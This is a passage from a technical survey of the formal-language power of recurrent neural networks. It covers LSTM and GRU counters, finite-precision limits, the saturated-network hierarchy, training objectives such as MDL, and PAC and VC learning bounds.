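The readout accepts if the counter's output is between −0.5 and 0.5, at least one b has occurred, and no a is misplaced. On aababb the counter also ends at 0, but the third cell ends at 1, so the network correctly rejects the string.

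It matters that one cell does the adding and subtracting, because a readout that received two separate totals through tanh could not tell which was larger once both passed about ten. In 32-bit arithmetic, tanh(10) and tanh(11) both round to 1.

### The 2018 separation

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) generalized this difference in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*. They assumed that the state has finite precision and that the network makes one update per symbol, so its running time is linear in the input length. Siegelmann and Sontag's network is universal only if both assumptions are dropped. Weiss and colleagues argued that under these assumptions the LSTM and the simple network with ReLU units are strictly stronger than the GRU and the simple network with a squashing activation such as tanh, which confines every unit to a bounded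 interval.

All four networks can recognise every regular language. The GRU, for instance, becomes a simple tanh network when $z = 0$ and $r = 1$. The LSTM and the ReLU network can also simulate a simplified counter machine, in which the change to each counter depends only on the symbol just read. For each counter the ReLU network keeps two running totals, as in the MAJORITY example.

A GRU or tanh network might spread a count over several units, for example as binary digits. Weiss and colleagues rule out a natural version of this for the tanh network. Suppose the signs of three units give the binary digits of a count, and one symbol raises the count by 1 while another lowers it by 1. Before the tanh, the middle unit receives $u + b_{\text{up}}$ or $u + b_{\text{down}}$, where $u$ depends only on the old state. From 1 (binary 001), going up gives 010 and going down gives 000, so $b_{\text{up}}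 > b_{\text{down}}$. From 3 (binary 011), going up gives 100 and going down gives 010, so $b_{\text{up}} < b_{\text{down}}$, which contradicts the first inequality.

Extra units don't help, because they only change $u$. But the proof applies only if the sign of each unit is a digit. Minsky's construction still gives a simple network that counts up and down within any fixed range, but it needs a separate unit for every pair of a count and a symbol.

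### What the trained networks did

Weiss and colleagues then trained LSTMs and GRUs with one layer and ten dimensions. They used training strings up to $n = 100$ for $a^n b^n$ and up to $n = 50$ for $a^n b^n c^n$, which needs two counters.

| Language | LSTM | GRU |
|---|---|---|
| $a^n b^n$ | Correct up to $n = 256$, then accepts $a^n b^{n+1}$ instead | Accepts $a^n b^{n+1}$ for $n > 38$; rejects $a^n b^n$ for $n > 198$ |
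| $a^n b^n c^n$ | Correct up to $n = 100$, then also accepts $a^n b^{n+1} c^n$; rejects $a^n b^n c^n$ for $n > 120$ | Already accepts $a^9 b^{10} c^{12}$; rejects $a^n b^n c^n$ for $n > 63$ |

They also tested each network on 1,000 strings that were in the language or close to it, with $n$ up to about 200 for $a^n b^n$ and 150 for $a^n b^n c^n$. The LSTM scored 100% on the first language and 98.6% on the second, while the GRU scored 87.0% and 86.9%. In plots of the LSTM's cells, one dimension rose and fell with the count for $a^n b^n$, and two did for $a^n b^n c^n$. The GRU's plots had no such clear pattern.

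The GRU made mistakes even at lengths it had trained on, although training ran until the networks were perfect on a held-out set. This is probably because Weiss and colleagues chose the block lengths in incorrect strings independently. With lengths up to 100, only about 1% of such strings have exactly one b too many, so a network could get all of these near misses wrong with little effect on its score.

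The LSTM's errors come from gates that are not fully saturated. Weiss and colleagues give the example of a cell that adds 0.99 for each a but subtracts only 0.98 for each b. After $n$ of each, the cell holds $0.01n$ instead of 0, and the error reaches half a count at $n = 50$. An error of about 0.002 per pair could explain a failure just after $n = 256$. The errors add up because an LSTM counter copies its old value forward at every step, whereas the parity network's thresholds remove small errors each time.

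A forget gate slightly below 1 does more damage, because it shrinks the whole count at every step. If $f = \sigma(5) \approx 0.993$ and the cell adds 1 each time, its value can never exceed $1/(1 - f)$, which is about 149. Rounding can prevent this loss. *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (2020) points out that a sigmoid in finite-precision arithmetic cannot come arbitrarily close to 0 or 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, $\sigma(18)$ is stored as exactly 1, so a forget gate with that value loses nothing.

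These failure lengths apply to particular small networks trained in 2018, not to all LSTMs and GRUs. In *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025), an LSTM reached perfect accuracy on every task, including those that require counting. The GRU's results have changed more since 2018. Merrill trained networks with only two hidden units to predict the next symbol in strings of the form $a^n b^n c$, with $n$ from 5 to 1,000, and tested them with $n$ from 2,000 to 2,200. The simple tanh network, the GRU and the LSTM all predicted at least 99.9% of symbols correctly. He conjectures that networks learn the pattern more easily by predicting every symbol than from one yes-or-no label per string.

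Merrill then added Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 to the state at each step. The LSTM stayed at 99.9%, while the tanh network fell to 49.9% and the GRU to 53.9%. All three still predicted the final c correctly, so the tanh network and the GRU had plausibly lost the count and were predicting c throughout the b's. The noise would have this effect if they had stored the count in tiny differences. If a single unit with values between −1 and 1 has to hold 2,000 different counts, neighbouring counts are on average only 0.001 apart, whereas in the LSTM's cell they can be 1 apart.

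### How many bits a counter needs

The claim that a finite-precision LSTM recognises $a^n b^n$ seems to contradict the rule that a network of fixed size and precision recognises only regular languages. The conflict seems even more direct for ReLU networks. In *On the Computational Power of RNNs*, Korsky and Berwick (2019) prove that finite-precision ReLU networks recognise exactly the regular languages, while Weiss and colleagues report that the same networks can also recognise some non-regular languages.

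The two papers mean different things by finite precision. Korsky and Berwick fix the total number of bits in each unit, so the earlier counting argument applies. Weiss and colleagues need counters without an upper limit. *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (2024) explains that, under their convention, a value may have only a fixed number of fractional bits but as many integer bits as it needs. After $n$ symbols a counter can hold any integer from $-n$ to $n$, so the precision grows with the input length, but only logarithmically. Merrill makes this assumption explicit by allowing each unit a number of bits proportional to $\log n$.

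This choice of which bits to leave unlimited favours the LSTM. Weiss and colleagues mention that a GRU could count by dividing a unit by a constant at each symbol. Since $\sigma(0)$ is exactly 1/2, a unit that starts at 1 can halve on every a and, with its gate saturated, keep its value on every b. A second unit does the reverse, and the two are equal exactly when the string has as many a's as b's. The method needs ever smaller numbers, which a fixed number of fractional bits cannot represent. In 32-bit floating point it works for at most about 150 of each symbol, after which both units have rounded to 0. The separation between the two architectures therefore depends partly on how precision is defined, though in floating-point arithmetic the LSTM's method reaches far higher counts.

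How high it can count depends on the number format. Hunhold (2024) proves in *Integer Representations in IEEE 754, OFP8, Bfloat16, Posit, and Takum Arithmetics* that a floating-point format with $m$ fraction bits can represent every integer up to $2^{m+1}$ but not the next one. Adding 1 to $2^{m+1}$ usually rounds back to $2^{m+1}$.

| Format | Fraction bits | Adding 1 stops working at |
|---|---|---|
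| 32-bit float | 23 | 16,777,216 ($2^{24}$) |
| 16-bit float | 10 | 2,048 |
| bfloat16 | 7 | 256 |

Suppose an LSTM stores its counter in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in machine learning, and reads 300 a's. The counter stops at 256, and 256 b's then bring it back to 0. The network therefore accepts $a^{300} b^{256}$ and rejects $a^{300} b^{300}$, even though its gates are perfectly saturated. Different rules for rounding and overflow would produce different errors. Weiss and colleagues' LSTM also first failed at 256, but this is a coincidence, since they trace that failure to unsaturated gates. Storing the cell in 32 bits raises the limit to over 16 million, even if the weights have 16 bits.

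### The 2020 hierarchy

Merrill, Weiss and colleagues (2020), in *A Formal Hierarchy of RNN Architectures*, compare architectures through their saturated versions. If $M_\theta(x)$ is the state that a network with weights $\theta$ reaches on the string $x$, the saturated network computes

$$\text{s-}M_\theta(x) = \lim_{N \to \infty} M_{N\theta}(x).$$

Multiplying all the weights by a growing $N$ pushes every gate towards 0 or 1 and every tanh activation towards −1 or 1, unless its input is exactly 0. If a saturated network recognises a language, then for any maximum length there is a finite $N$ that makes the ordinary network correct on all strings up to that length. The required $N$ may grow with the length, as the forget gate example shows.

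The hierarchy measures memory by the number of states a network can reach after $n$ symbols. A saturated tanh network with $d$ units has at most $2^d$ states and a saturated GRU at most $3^d$, regardless of $n$. The cells of a saturated LSTM can take up to $(2n + 1)^d$ combinations of values, which is polynomial in $n$.

The other criterion, rational recurrence, concerns the kind of update. A weighted finite automaton assigns a number to each string by multiplying a starting vector by one fixed matrix per symbol and then taking a fixed linear combination of the resulting vector's entries. An architecture is rationally recurrent if automata of this kind can compute every coordinate of its state. By a classical result, a weighted automaton can compute a function $f$ on strings exactly when the infinite table with $f(uv)$ in row $u$ and column $v$ has finite rank.

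The difference between the numbers of a's and b's passes the test. With $a^i$ as the rows and $b^j$ as the columns, the entries are $i - j$, and that block has rank 2. If the count stops at 0 instead of going negative, the entries are $\max(i - j, 0)$, and the table begins

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 & 0\\ 1 & 0 & 0 & 0\\ 2 & 1 & 0 & 0\\ 3 & 2 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first $n$ rows and columns have rank $n - 1$, so the full rank is infinite and no weighted automaton computes this function. An LSTM can compute it on these strings by closing its input gate when a b arrives and the counter is already at 0. The LSTM is therefore not rationally recurrent.

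The quasi-recurrent network (QRNN), a faster relative of the LSTM, computes its gates from only the last few input symbols, never from the hidden state. It can count, but the count cannot influence any later update.

| Saturated model | States reachable after $n$ symbols | Rationally recurrent |
|---|---|---|
| Simple tanh network, GRU | Constant | Yes |
| QRNN | Polynomial in $n$ | Yes |
| LSTM | Polynomial in $n$ | No |
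| Weighted finite automaton | Exponential in $n$ | Yes |

Consider the strings that begin with $a^n b^n$ for some $n > 0$ and continue in any way. An LSTM can detect when its counter returns to 0 and store that fact. Merrill and colleagues prove that a one-layer QRNN cannot recognise this language with any readout, however powerful. For a large $j$, they compare

$$a^j b^j a^j b^j a^j b^j \quad\text{and}\quad a^j b^{j-1} a^j b^{j+1} a^j b^j.$$

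Only the first is in the language. Moving a single b from one long block to another changes the order of the QRNN's updates but not which updates occur. Sums don't depend on order, and any counter the network resets will reset again in the ending that both strings share, so the final states are identical. A second QRNN layer avoids this problem, so the result applies only to a single layer.

Some models in the hierarchy cannot be ranked against each other, because each can compute something the other cannot. A weighted automaton can convert a binary string into its numerical value, which grows exponentially with the string's length. None of the four networks can do this, even without saturation, because their states grow at most linearly. But the LSTM can compute $\max(i - j, 0)$, and the weighted automaton cannot.

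In saturated networks, the limits on memory can appear at ordinary string lengths. To check a string made of a word $w$, a marker and $w$ reversed, a network must reach a different state for every possible $w$. After $m$ symbols, an LSTM with ten cells has at most $(2(2m + 1))^{10}$ combinations of cell values and output gates. At $m = 85$ this is less than $2^{85}$, the number of binary words of that length, so the network must misclassify some string of 171 symbols. The bound does not apply to a trained LSTM with unsaturated gates, since ten 32-bit cells have $2^{320}$ possible settings.

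Merrill and colleagues only conjecture that the same order holds for what trained, unsaturated networks can learn. Their original experiments appeared to support this strongly, but they had accidentally used a weaker QRNN whose input and forget gates sum to 1, like the GRU's. In the corrected runs, the networks trained on strings of 64 symbols. One task was to recognise strings in which the numbers of a's and b's differ by less than 5. Every network was perfect at length 64, including the one-layer QRNN with a linear readout, which the theory predicts will fail. On longer strings, that QRNN's accuracy fell sooner than the others'. Merrill and colleagues explain that length 64 is a poor test because strings that short rarely contain a difference that was absent from training, so even a finite automaton could do well. In a random string of 64 symbols, the difference has a standard deviation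 of 8, and more than 95% of such strings end with a difference of at most 16.

A network with enough memory may also fail to learn to use it. In Merrill's 2019 experiments, networks were trained to reverse binary strings of about 10 symbols, then tested on strings of about 50. A plain LSTM scored 51.6% on the longer strings. Adding attention, which lets the network read all its earlier states, gives it exponentially many reachable states, enough in principle to reverse a string of any length. That network scored 100% on held-out strings of the training length but 51.7% on the longer ones.

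## Training networks to count when a correct network is known to exist

When a trained LSTM loses count, the optimiser may have failed to find good weights, and more training or different starting weights might help. Or the training objective, the number the optimiser tries to minimise, may be lower for a network that counts wrongly than for one that counts correctly. In *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) tried to separate these explanations by building a correct LSTM for $a^n b^n$ by hand and scoring it under the usual objectives.

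### The hand-built network

The network predicts the next symbol of a string instead of accepting or rejecting it. The strings come from a random process that adds another pair of a and b with probability 0.7 and stops with probability 0.3. A correct network must therefore output these probabilities:

| Last symbol read | Correct prediction |
|---|---|
| Start marker | a with probability 0.7, end marker with 0.3 |
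| a | a with probability 0.7, b with 0.3 |
| b, with fewer b's than a's so far | b |
| b, with equal numbers | End marker |

Three cells are enough. The start marker sets the first two to 1, and they keep that value. The third adds 1 for each a and subtracts 1 for each b. The output gate opens only the first cell after the start marker, only the second after an a, and only the third after a b. The output vector therefore has one non-zero entry, except when a b brings the count to 0 and every entry is 0. The readout can distinguish these four cases, and it maps each to a row of the table.

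Lan and colleagues use weights and biases of 127 or 254 to keep the gates saturated. The network was correct for every $n$ from 1 to 1,500, and they say it can be shown to be correct for all $n$. The number format still limits how high it can count in practice.

### What the usual objectives prefer

The standard objective for predicting symbols is cross-entropy. If the network gave probability $q$ to the symbol that actually came next, the loss for that symbol is $-\ln q$, which is close to 0 when $q$ is close to 1 and is 0.69 when $q$ is 0.5. Training minimises the average loss over all symbols. Even the correct network has an average loss of about 0.36 here, because it can't predict from the earlier symbols when the a's will end.

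A network can lower its cross-entropy by fitting chance patterns in the training sample, which is called overfitting. L1 regularisation is meant to prevent this by adding $\lambda \sum |w_i|$ to the loss, and L2 regularisation adds $\lambda \sum w_i^2$, where the $w_i$ are the weights and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Early stopping ends training when the loss on a separate validation set stops improving. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training.

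Lan and colleagues trained LSTMs of the same size as the hand-built one in 3,360 configurations, varying all of these techniques, the amount of data, the initial weights and the random seed. The network with the lowest validation loss used early stopping but no penalty or dropout. It was trained on strings up to $n = 21$ and validated on strings from $n = 22$ to $n = 71$. It was correct up to $n = 72$, just beyond the longest validation strings, but from $n = 73$ it began to accept $a^n b^{n-1}$. On strings up to $n = 1{,}500$ it predicted 77.3% of the fully determined symbols correctly.

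The table gives the lowest loss that Lan and colleagues found in a sampled region around each network, with $\lambda = 0.1$ for the penalties. The last row is for the objective they propose instead.

| Objective | Hand-built | Best trained | Best trained without early stopping or penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.358 | 0.358 | 0.357 |
| Cross-entropy + L1 | 250 | 16.7 | 18.5 |
| Cross-entropy + L2 | 37,200 | 42.3 | 58.0 |
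| Minimum description length | 3,920 | 5,880 | 5,870 |

Cross-entropy barely distinguishes the networks. This random process generates a string with $n \ge 73$ only about once in 200 billion samples (probability $0.7^{73}$), so miscounting such strings adds practically nothing to a network's loss. The network in the last column even has a slightly lower loss than the correct one, although it predicted only 65% of the determined symbols correctly.

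The penalties favour the wrong networks much more strongly, because saturated gates need large weights. Using 127 exaggerates the difference, since an input of 18 already saturates a gate in 32-bit arithmetic. But with 18, the L1 penalty alone would still be about 44, more than twice the trained network's total loss. Lan and colleagues cite a proof by Nadine El-Naggar and colleagues that in a one-layer ReLU network, too, the weights for exact counting do not minimise common loss functions.

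These comparisons do not rule out that some other correct LSTM lies at a minimum of the L1 or L2 objective, a possibility that Lan and colleagues acknowledge but consider unlikely.

### Counting the bits in a network

The minimum description length (MDL) objective is

$$|H| + |D : H|,$$

where $|H|$ is the number of bits needed to write down the network and $|D : H|$ is the number needed to write down the data with the network's help. Suppose someone has to send the training strings to a colleague. They can send the network first and then a code based on its predictions, in which a symbol with predicted probability $q$ takes about $-\log_2 q$ bits. The second term is therefore cross-entropy again, measured in bits and added up over the data.

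The first term depends on how weights are encoded. Lan and colleagues encode each weight as a sign bit and a fraction. They write each whole number in the fraction as one 1 for each of its binary digits, then a 0, then the digits themselves. The number 5 is 101 in binary, so its code is 1110101, and the weight $2/5$ takes 13 bits in all. The weight 127 takes 19 bits, while 0.127, which is $127/1000$, takes 37. L1, by contrast, penalizes 127 a thousand times as much as 0.127.

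A small weight can hold a lot of information, as in Siegelmann and Sontag's construction, where one number between 0 and 1 holds a whole stack. L1 and L2 barely penalize such a weight, but MDL penalizes every digit. Fitting an accident of the sample usually takes very specific weights, which reduce the total description length only if they save more bits on the data than it takes to encode them. The hand-built network and the best trained one fit the data almost equally well, so nearly all of the 1,960-bit difference between their description lengths comes from the trained network's more complicated weights.

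Lan and colleagues also scored a grid of networks in a random plane through the hand-built one, and the hand-built network had the best MDL score. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of that network's weights are 0 or ±127, and almost any random step turns them into long fractions. The first term of the MDL score would rise in the same way around any network with such simple weights, whether or not it was correct.

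### Searching with the new objective

Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, ran a more demanding test by putting a correct network into the starting population of a search and checking whether the search kept it. Gradient descent cannot minimise $|H|$, which jumps as the weights change, so they used a genetic algorithm. It repeatedly draws two networks from the population and replaces the worse one with a randomly altered copy of the better one. The alterations can change weights and activation functions, or add or remove units and connections.

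The search takes a lot of computation, even for very small networks. Each run used 252 processor cores for up to 48 hours, or about 12,000 core-hours, while the corresponding gradient descent experiments took less than an hour on a personal computer. The search can also fail. According to Abudy and colleagues, an earlier MDL search from 2022 learned several languages perfectly but failed on Dyck-2, the language of correctly matched brackets of two types.

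The table shows how far the final network's test loss was above the theoretical optimum, in per cent. Dyck-1 has one type of bracket, and the last two languages are nested sums and a tiny fragment of English.

| Language | MDL | L1 | L2 | No penalty, limited size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a^n b^n$ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 11.4 | 13.0 |
| $a^n b^n c^n$ | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| Dyck-1 | 0.1 | 7.5 | 10.7 | 15.1 |
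| Dyck-2 | 2.0 | 16.1 | 21.3 | 12.5 |
| Nested sums | −0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 7.0 |
| Toy English | 2.0 | 12.6 | 21.0 | 39.4 |

MDL did best on every language, but it did not always keep a correct network. On Dyck-2 it replaced a correct network of 579 bits with one of 327 bits that needed about 9 more bits to encode the training data and did worse on the test. The MDL network for toy English gave probability zero to a symbol that can occur. In both cases the faulty network scored better on the objective than the correct one MDL started with, although some shorter correct network might have scored better than either. More data should reduce this problem, because the encoding of the data gets longer as the sample grows and the encoding of the network does not.

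Abudy and colleagues also ran ordinary gradient descent on three of the languages, starting from correct weights. Training moved the weights away from the correct solution under all the standard objectives, but often not far. On $a^n b^n c^n$, the test loss rose to 2.1% above the optimum with an L2 penalty, but only 0.1% with no penalty.

### Easy and hard negative examples

A network that learns to accept or reject strings also needs examples of incorrect strings, and its score depends heavily on how these are chosen. Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024), in *Precision, Stability, and Generalization*, trained LSTMs and second-order networks, whose update multiplies the input by the hidden state, on eight counter and bracket languages. They used strings of up to 40 symbols for training and 41 to 500 for testing, with ten random seeds. For two of the counter languages they compared three sets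 of incorrect strings:

- "hard 0" consists of random strings;
- "hard 1" consists of strings close to a correct one, with an edit distance of at most a quarter of their length;
- "hard 2" consists of strings that keep the structure of the language but break its rule, such as $a^{n-1} b^{n+1} c^n$.

In the baseline networks, the weights stayed frozen at their random initial values and only the final classifier was trained. The table gives mean test accuracy in per cent.

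| Language | Incorrect strings | LSTM | LSTM, frozen | Second-order | Second-order, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a^n b^n c^n$ | hard 0 | 99.3 | 93.1 | 99.3 | 83.3 |
| | hard 1 | 90.2 | 78.6 | 97.3 | 69.7 |
| | hard 2 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 82.1 | 69.9 |
| $a^n b^n c^n d^n$ | hard 0 | 99.4 | 95.9 | 98.9 | 87.5 |
| | hard 1 | 90.5 | 79.6 | 96.1 | 71.7 |
| | hard 2 | 71.7 | 74.5 | 80.8 | 70.7 |

On hard 2, the fully trained LSTMs were on average no better than LSTMs with random weights. Their results varied widely between seeds, and the best runs reached 87.5% and 85.8%. Each set of incorrect strings was used in training as well as testing, so the table's results for each set come from different networks, and part of the fall may come from harder training.

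A network can score well against random negatives by checking only the last symbol. A random string of a's, b's and c's ends in c one time in three, so a rule that accepts every string ending in c is right on all the correct strings and two thirds of the random ones, or 83.3% of a balanced test. With four letters, the same kind of rule scores 87.5%. The frozen second-order networks got exactly these scores, so their classifiers had probably learned only to check the last symbol.

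A slightly better rule is to check that all the a's come before the b's and all the b's before the c's, which an automaton with four states can do. Fewer than one in $10^{25}$ random strings of 60 symbols pass this check, so the automaton would score practically 100% on hard 0 without counting at all. If the negative examples were strings such as $a^{n-1} b^{n+1} c^n$, it would accept everything and score 50%.

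Dave and colleagues attribute the failures to unstable counters. In their plots for Dyck-1, the LSTM's cell value changed steadily over a run of opening brackets, then collapsed when the network read a closing bracket. They argue that random negative examples hide this collapse because the classifier can distinguish them from valid strings by other features.

### Two surveys of trained networks

*Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2022) compared trained networks with the theory on a much larger scale, using 20,910 models and 15 tasks. The Chomsky hierarchy ranks languages by the memory needed to recognise them. Regular languages need only a finite automaton, context-free languages also need a stack, and context-sensitive languages need a tape whose maximum length depends on the length of the input. Deterministic context-free languages are those that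 an automaton with a stack can recognise with at most one possible move at each step.

Delétang and colleagues trained networks on sequences of up to 40 symbols and tested them on sequences of 41 to 500. The networks included simple RNNs, LSTMs, and RNNs with an attached stack or tape. They counted a task as solved if the best of ten seeds averaged at least 90% accuracy. The table compares each network's results with the level where the theory places it.

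| Network | Expected to solve | Solved | Solved beyond expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple RNN | 4 regular tasks | 4 | 0 |
| LSTM | 4 regular tasks and 1 counting task | 5 | 0 |
| RNN with stack | 8 tasks up to deterministic context-free | 7 | 0 |
| RNN with tape | All 15 tasks | 11 | – |

The ranking predicts these results well, and every time it is wrong, a network failed a task it should have been able to solve. Delétang and colleagues point out that multiplication takes quadratic time, which these networks do not have. This probably explains two of the tape network's failures, binary multiplication and square roots. The tape network also scored only 70.7% on sorting a list of small integers, while the LSTM scored 99.3%, even though a tape can do everything a set of counters can.

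The close match is somewhat surprising, because the theorems do not rule out success at these lengths. A simple RNN with 256 units of 32 bits has far more states than it needs to store 500 binary symbols, yet the best one scored only 62% at reversing a string, where guessing gives 50%. This fits Merrill's conjecture that the capacity of saturated networks predicts what training will find, since 256 saturated tanh units have at most $2^{256}$ states, too few to store 500 binary symbols.

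Delétang and colleagues also examined the hidden states of an RNN that had solved parity. The states formed four clusters, one for each combination of the parity so far and the last symbol read. The clusters match the four units of Minsky's construction for parity.

Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024), in *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, object that most of the theory is about accepting or rejecting strings, whereas the networks in the earlier survey turned one string into another. They trained simple RNNs, LSTMs and transformers (networks that use attention instead of recurrence) to recognise 18 languages. Half of the candidates for incorrect strings were random, and half were correct strings with a few random edits. Training strings had at most 40 symbols and test strings at most 500. For each language and architecture, they trained 40 networks with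 validation strings of up to 40 symbols and 40 with validation strings of up to 80, for a total of 4,320 networks.

With the longer validation strings, the best simple RNN was perfect on six of the seven regular languages. The best LSTM was perfect on five of them and on MAJORITY, where the simple RNN reached 95%. No network was perfect on any other non-regular language. So far this follows the theory, but there are exceptions:

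- None of the three architectures exceeded 93% on a regular language that involves moving around a circle of five positions, although RNNs and LSTMs had solved the related task perfectly in the earlier survey. They mostly accepted strings in the right format with the wrong final position.
- On the sorting language, the best simple RNN reached 96% and the best LSTM only 83%. In the earlier survey, the simple RNN had scored 27.9% and the LSTM 99.3%.
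- With the shorter validation strings, LSTMs averaged 90% on parity and simple RNNs 71%, even though both can represent it exactly.

The two surveys' scores are hard to compare directly. Simple RNNs reached 95% at recognising a string followed by a marker and its reversal, but this does not mean they had learned to reverse strings. Many incorrect strings have obvious faults, such as a missing marker, so a network can reject them without comparing the two halves. Butoi and colleagues also used five layers and dropout, while Delétang and colleagues used one layer and no dropout. Butoi and colleagues suggest this difference may explain the simple RNN's better results.

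Merrill conjectured that networks learn more easily from predicting every symbol than from one label per string. Butoi and colleagues tested this by training networks on next-symbol objectives in addition to the yes-or-no label. One added objective was crucial for the simple RNN on one language, but another made the LSTM worse on parity. Training on the label alone worked best more often than any combination did.

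### What a failure in training can establish

None of these failures proves that a function is unlearnable. Delétang and colleagues say that weights that solve a task might exist even when their training did not find them, and that a different objective or data set might find them. The strength of this argument depends on which part of the training one proposes to change.

Different training data might well have changed Lan and colleagues' result. They varied the number of strings from 500 to 10,000, but always drew them from the same random process. Ten times as many strings would typically raise the largest $n$ in the sample by only six or seven, so even their largest training sets contained no long strings. Merrill's LSTMs, which trained on much longer strings, still made almost no errors at twice the training length. Lan and colleagues conclude that the failure is inherent in the way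 current models are trained. Their evidence supports the narrower conclusion that minimizing cross-entropy on short strings does little to make a network count correctly on long ones, and that penalties on large weights make the problem worse.

Standard objectives can also work very well when the task needs no counter. In *RNN Generalization to Omega-Regular Languages*, Pert, Alrajeh and Russo (2025) trained simple RNNs with cross-entropy and a small L2 penalty on 27 tasks, based on specifications for systems such as lifts and traffic lights. The specifications describe infinite sequences, which the networks received as a finite beginning and a part that repeats forever. The corresponding automata had between 3 and 105 states. After training on sequences of up to 64 symbols, 25 of the networks were at least 98% accurate on sequences of 65 to 512 symbols. An L2 penalty alone therefore does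 not rule out generalization to longer sequences. However, these tasks also tolerate small errors better, because the errors need not build up as they do in an LSTM counter.

The reply is weaker as a defence of a particular trained network. Someone who uses an LSTM trained on short strings gets the weights that training produced, even though the hand-built network shows that better weights exist.

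Success in training is also easy to overestimate. The two remaining networks in Pert and colleagues' experiment were perfect throughout the training range and well beyond it, but one began to fail at length 300 and the other at 345, and both then fell to the level of guessing. Both would have passed a test that stopped at 256 symbols, four times the length of the longest training sequence.

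## What has been proved about learning recurrent networks from data

No matter how many training runs fail, another procedure might succeed. Learning theorists try to prove how many examples a learner needs and whether any algorithm can find a good hypothesis from them in a reasonable time.

### Learning with a margin for error

The standard definition is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. A learner receives random examples from a distribution $D$, each labelled by an unknown function $F$ from a known class, and returns a hypothesis $h$. The error of $h$ is the probability that $h(x) \neq F(x)$ for a new $x$ from $D$. The learner must achieve

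$$\Pr[\text{error}(h) \le \epsilon] \ge 1 - \delta$$

for every $F$ in the class, every distribution $D$, and every $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ between 0 and 1. It is efficient if its running time is polynomial in $1/\epsilon$, $1/\delta$ and the size of the problem.

For a finite class $\mathcal{C}$, a short calculation gives a sufficient number of examples. A hypothesis with error above $\epsilon$ agrees with $m$ random examples with probability at most $(1-\epsilon)^m \le e^{-\epsilon m}$. The chance that any such hypothesis in the class fits all the examples is therefore at most $|\mathcal{C}|e^{-\epsilon m}$, which is below $\delta$ once

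$$m \ge \frac{\ln|\mathcal{C}| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon}.$$

There are at most about $10^{430}$ automata with 100 states that read 0s and 1s. With $\epsilon = \delta = 0.01$, about 100,000 examples are enough to ensure, with 99% probability, that every 100-state automaton that fits them all is at least 99% accurate.

The definition measures error on the distribution that supplied the training examples, so a hypothesis can satisfy it while being wrong on rare inputs. By this standard, the best LSTM that Lan and colleagues trained has learned its language almost perfectly, because the strings it miscounts hardly ever occur.

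Infinite classes need a different measure of size. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling those inputs yes or no, it contains a function that produces the labels. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. For example, the rules "accept $x$ if $x > a$" on the number line have VC dimension 1, because they can give a single point either label, but no such rule accepts the smaller of two points and rejects the larger. Rules that accept an interval have VC dimension 2. Under the least favourable distribution, the number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension.

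### When longer sequences need more data

For a feedforward network, the VC dimension depends on the architecture alone. Koiran and Sontag, in *Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension of Recurrent Neural Networks*, proved that for recurrent networks it can also depend on the length of the input. The table gives their bounds, without constant factors, for $w$ weights, $n$ units and inputs of length $k$. For each lower bound, some architecture with $w$ weights reaches it when $k$ is large enough.

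| Activation | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | | $w \log k$ |
| Threshold, inputs 0 or 1 | | $wn + w\log w$ |
| Threshold, real inputs | $w\log(k/w)$ | $w^2 + w\log(wk)$ |
| Nonlinear polynomial | $wk$ | $wk$ |
| Piecewise polynomial, such as ReLU | $wk$ | $w^2k$ |
| Standard sigmoid | $wk$ | $w^4k^2$ |

Several of the upper bounds come from unfolding the network, which turns $k$ steps into a feedforward network with $k$ layers. The lower bounds show that, for most activations, the true figures are not much smaller than these upper bounds, even though all the layers share the same weights.

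The reason is that one real number can hold $k$ separate labels. Koiran and Sontag count the starting state among the weights, and use one linear unit $x$ and one threshold unit $y$ with the updates

$$x' = 2x - y, \qquad y' = H(4x - 2y - 1).$$

If $x$ starts at half of a binary fraction and $y$ starts at 0, then $y$ produces the fraction's digits in order. The binary fraction 0.1011, which is 11/16, stores the labels 1, 0, 1. The extra 1 at the end keeps the calculation from landing exactly on the threshold.

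| Step | $x$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11/32 | 0 |
| 1 | 11/16 | 1 |
| 2 | 3/8 | 0 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 1 |

With a few more units, the network can shatter the $k$ sequences that are 0 everywhere except for a 1 in one position. The added units make it output whatever digit $y$ holds when the 1 arrives, so changing the starting number gives these sequences any labels we like. Using more starting numbers, and a different input value to select each, gives a VC dimension proportional to $wk$. Sigmoid units can imitate the linear and threshold units on any finite set of inputs, so the same bound applies to sigmoid networks.

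Siegelmann and Sontag used this trick to store a stack in one unit, and here too it depends on precision. If each weight has $p$ bits, there are at most $2^{wp}$ different networks, so the VC dimension is at most $wp$ at any sequence length. For 1,000 weights of 32 bits, the formula for finite classes gives about 2.2 million examples at $\epsilon = \delta = 0.01$. For threshold networks that read 0s and 1s, the bound does not involve $k$ even if weight precision is unlimited, because their state is $n$ bits and only finitely many update functions are possible.

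These figures concern the amount of data. They assume that the learner can find a hypothesis that fits it.

### Automata that no efficient algorithm learns

Small recurrent networks can represent every small automaton, by Minsky's construction. Kearns and Valiant (1994), in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, proved that no efficient algorithm PAC-learns all small automata from random labelled examples, provided that certain cryptographic problems, such as breaking RSA, are as hard as people believe.

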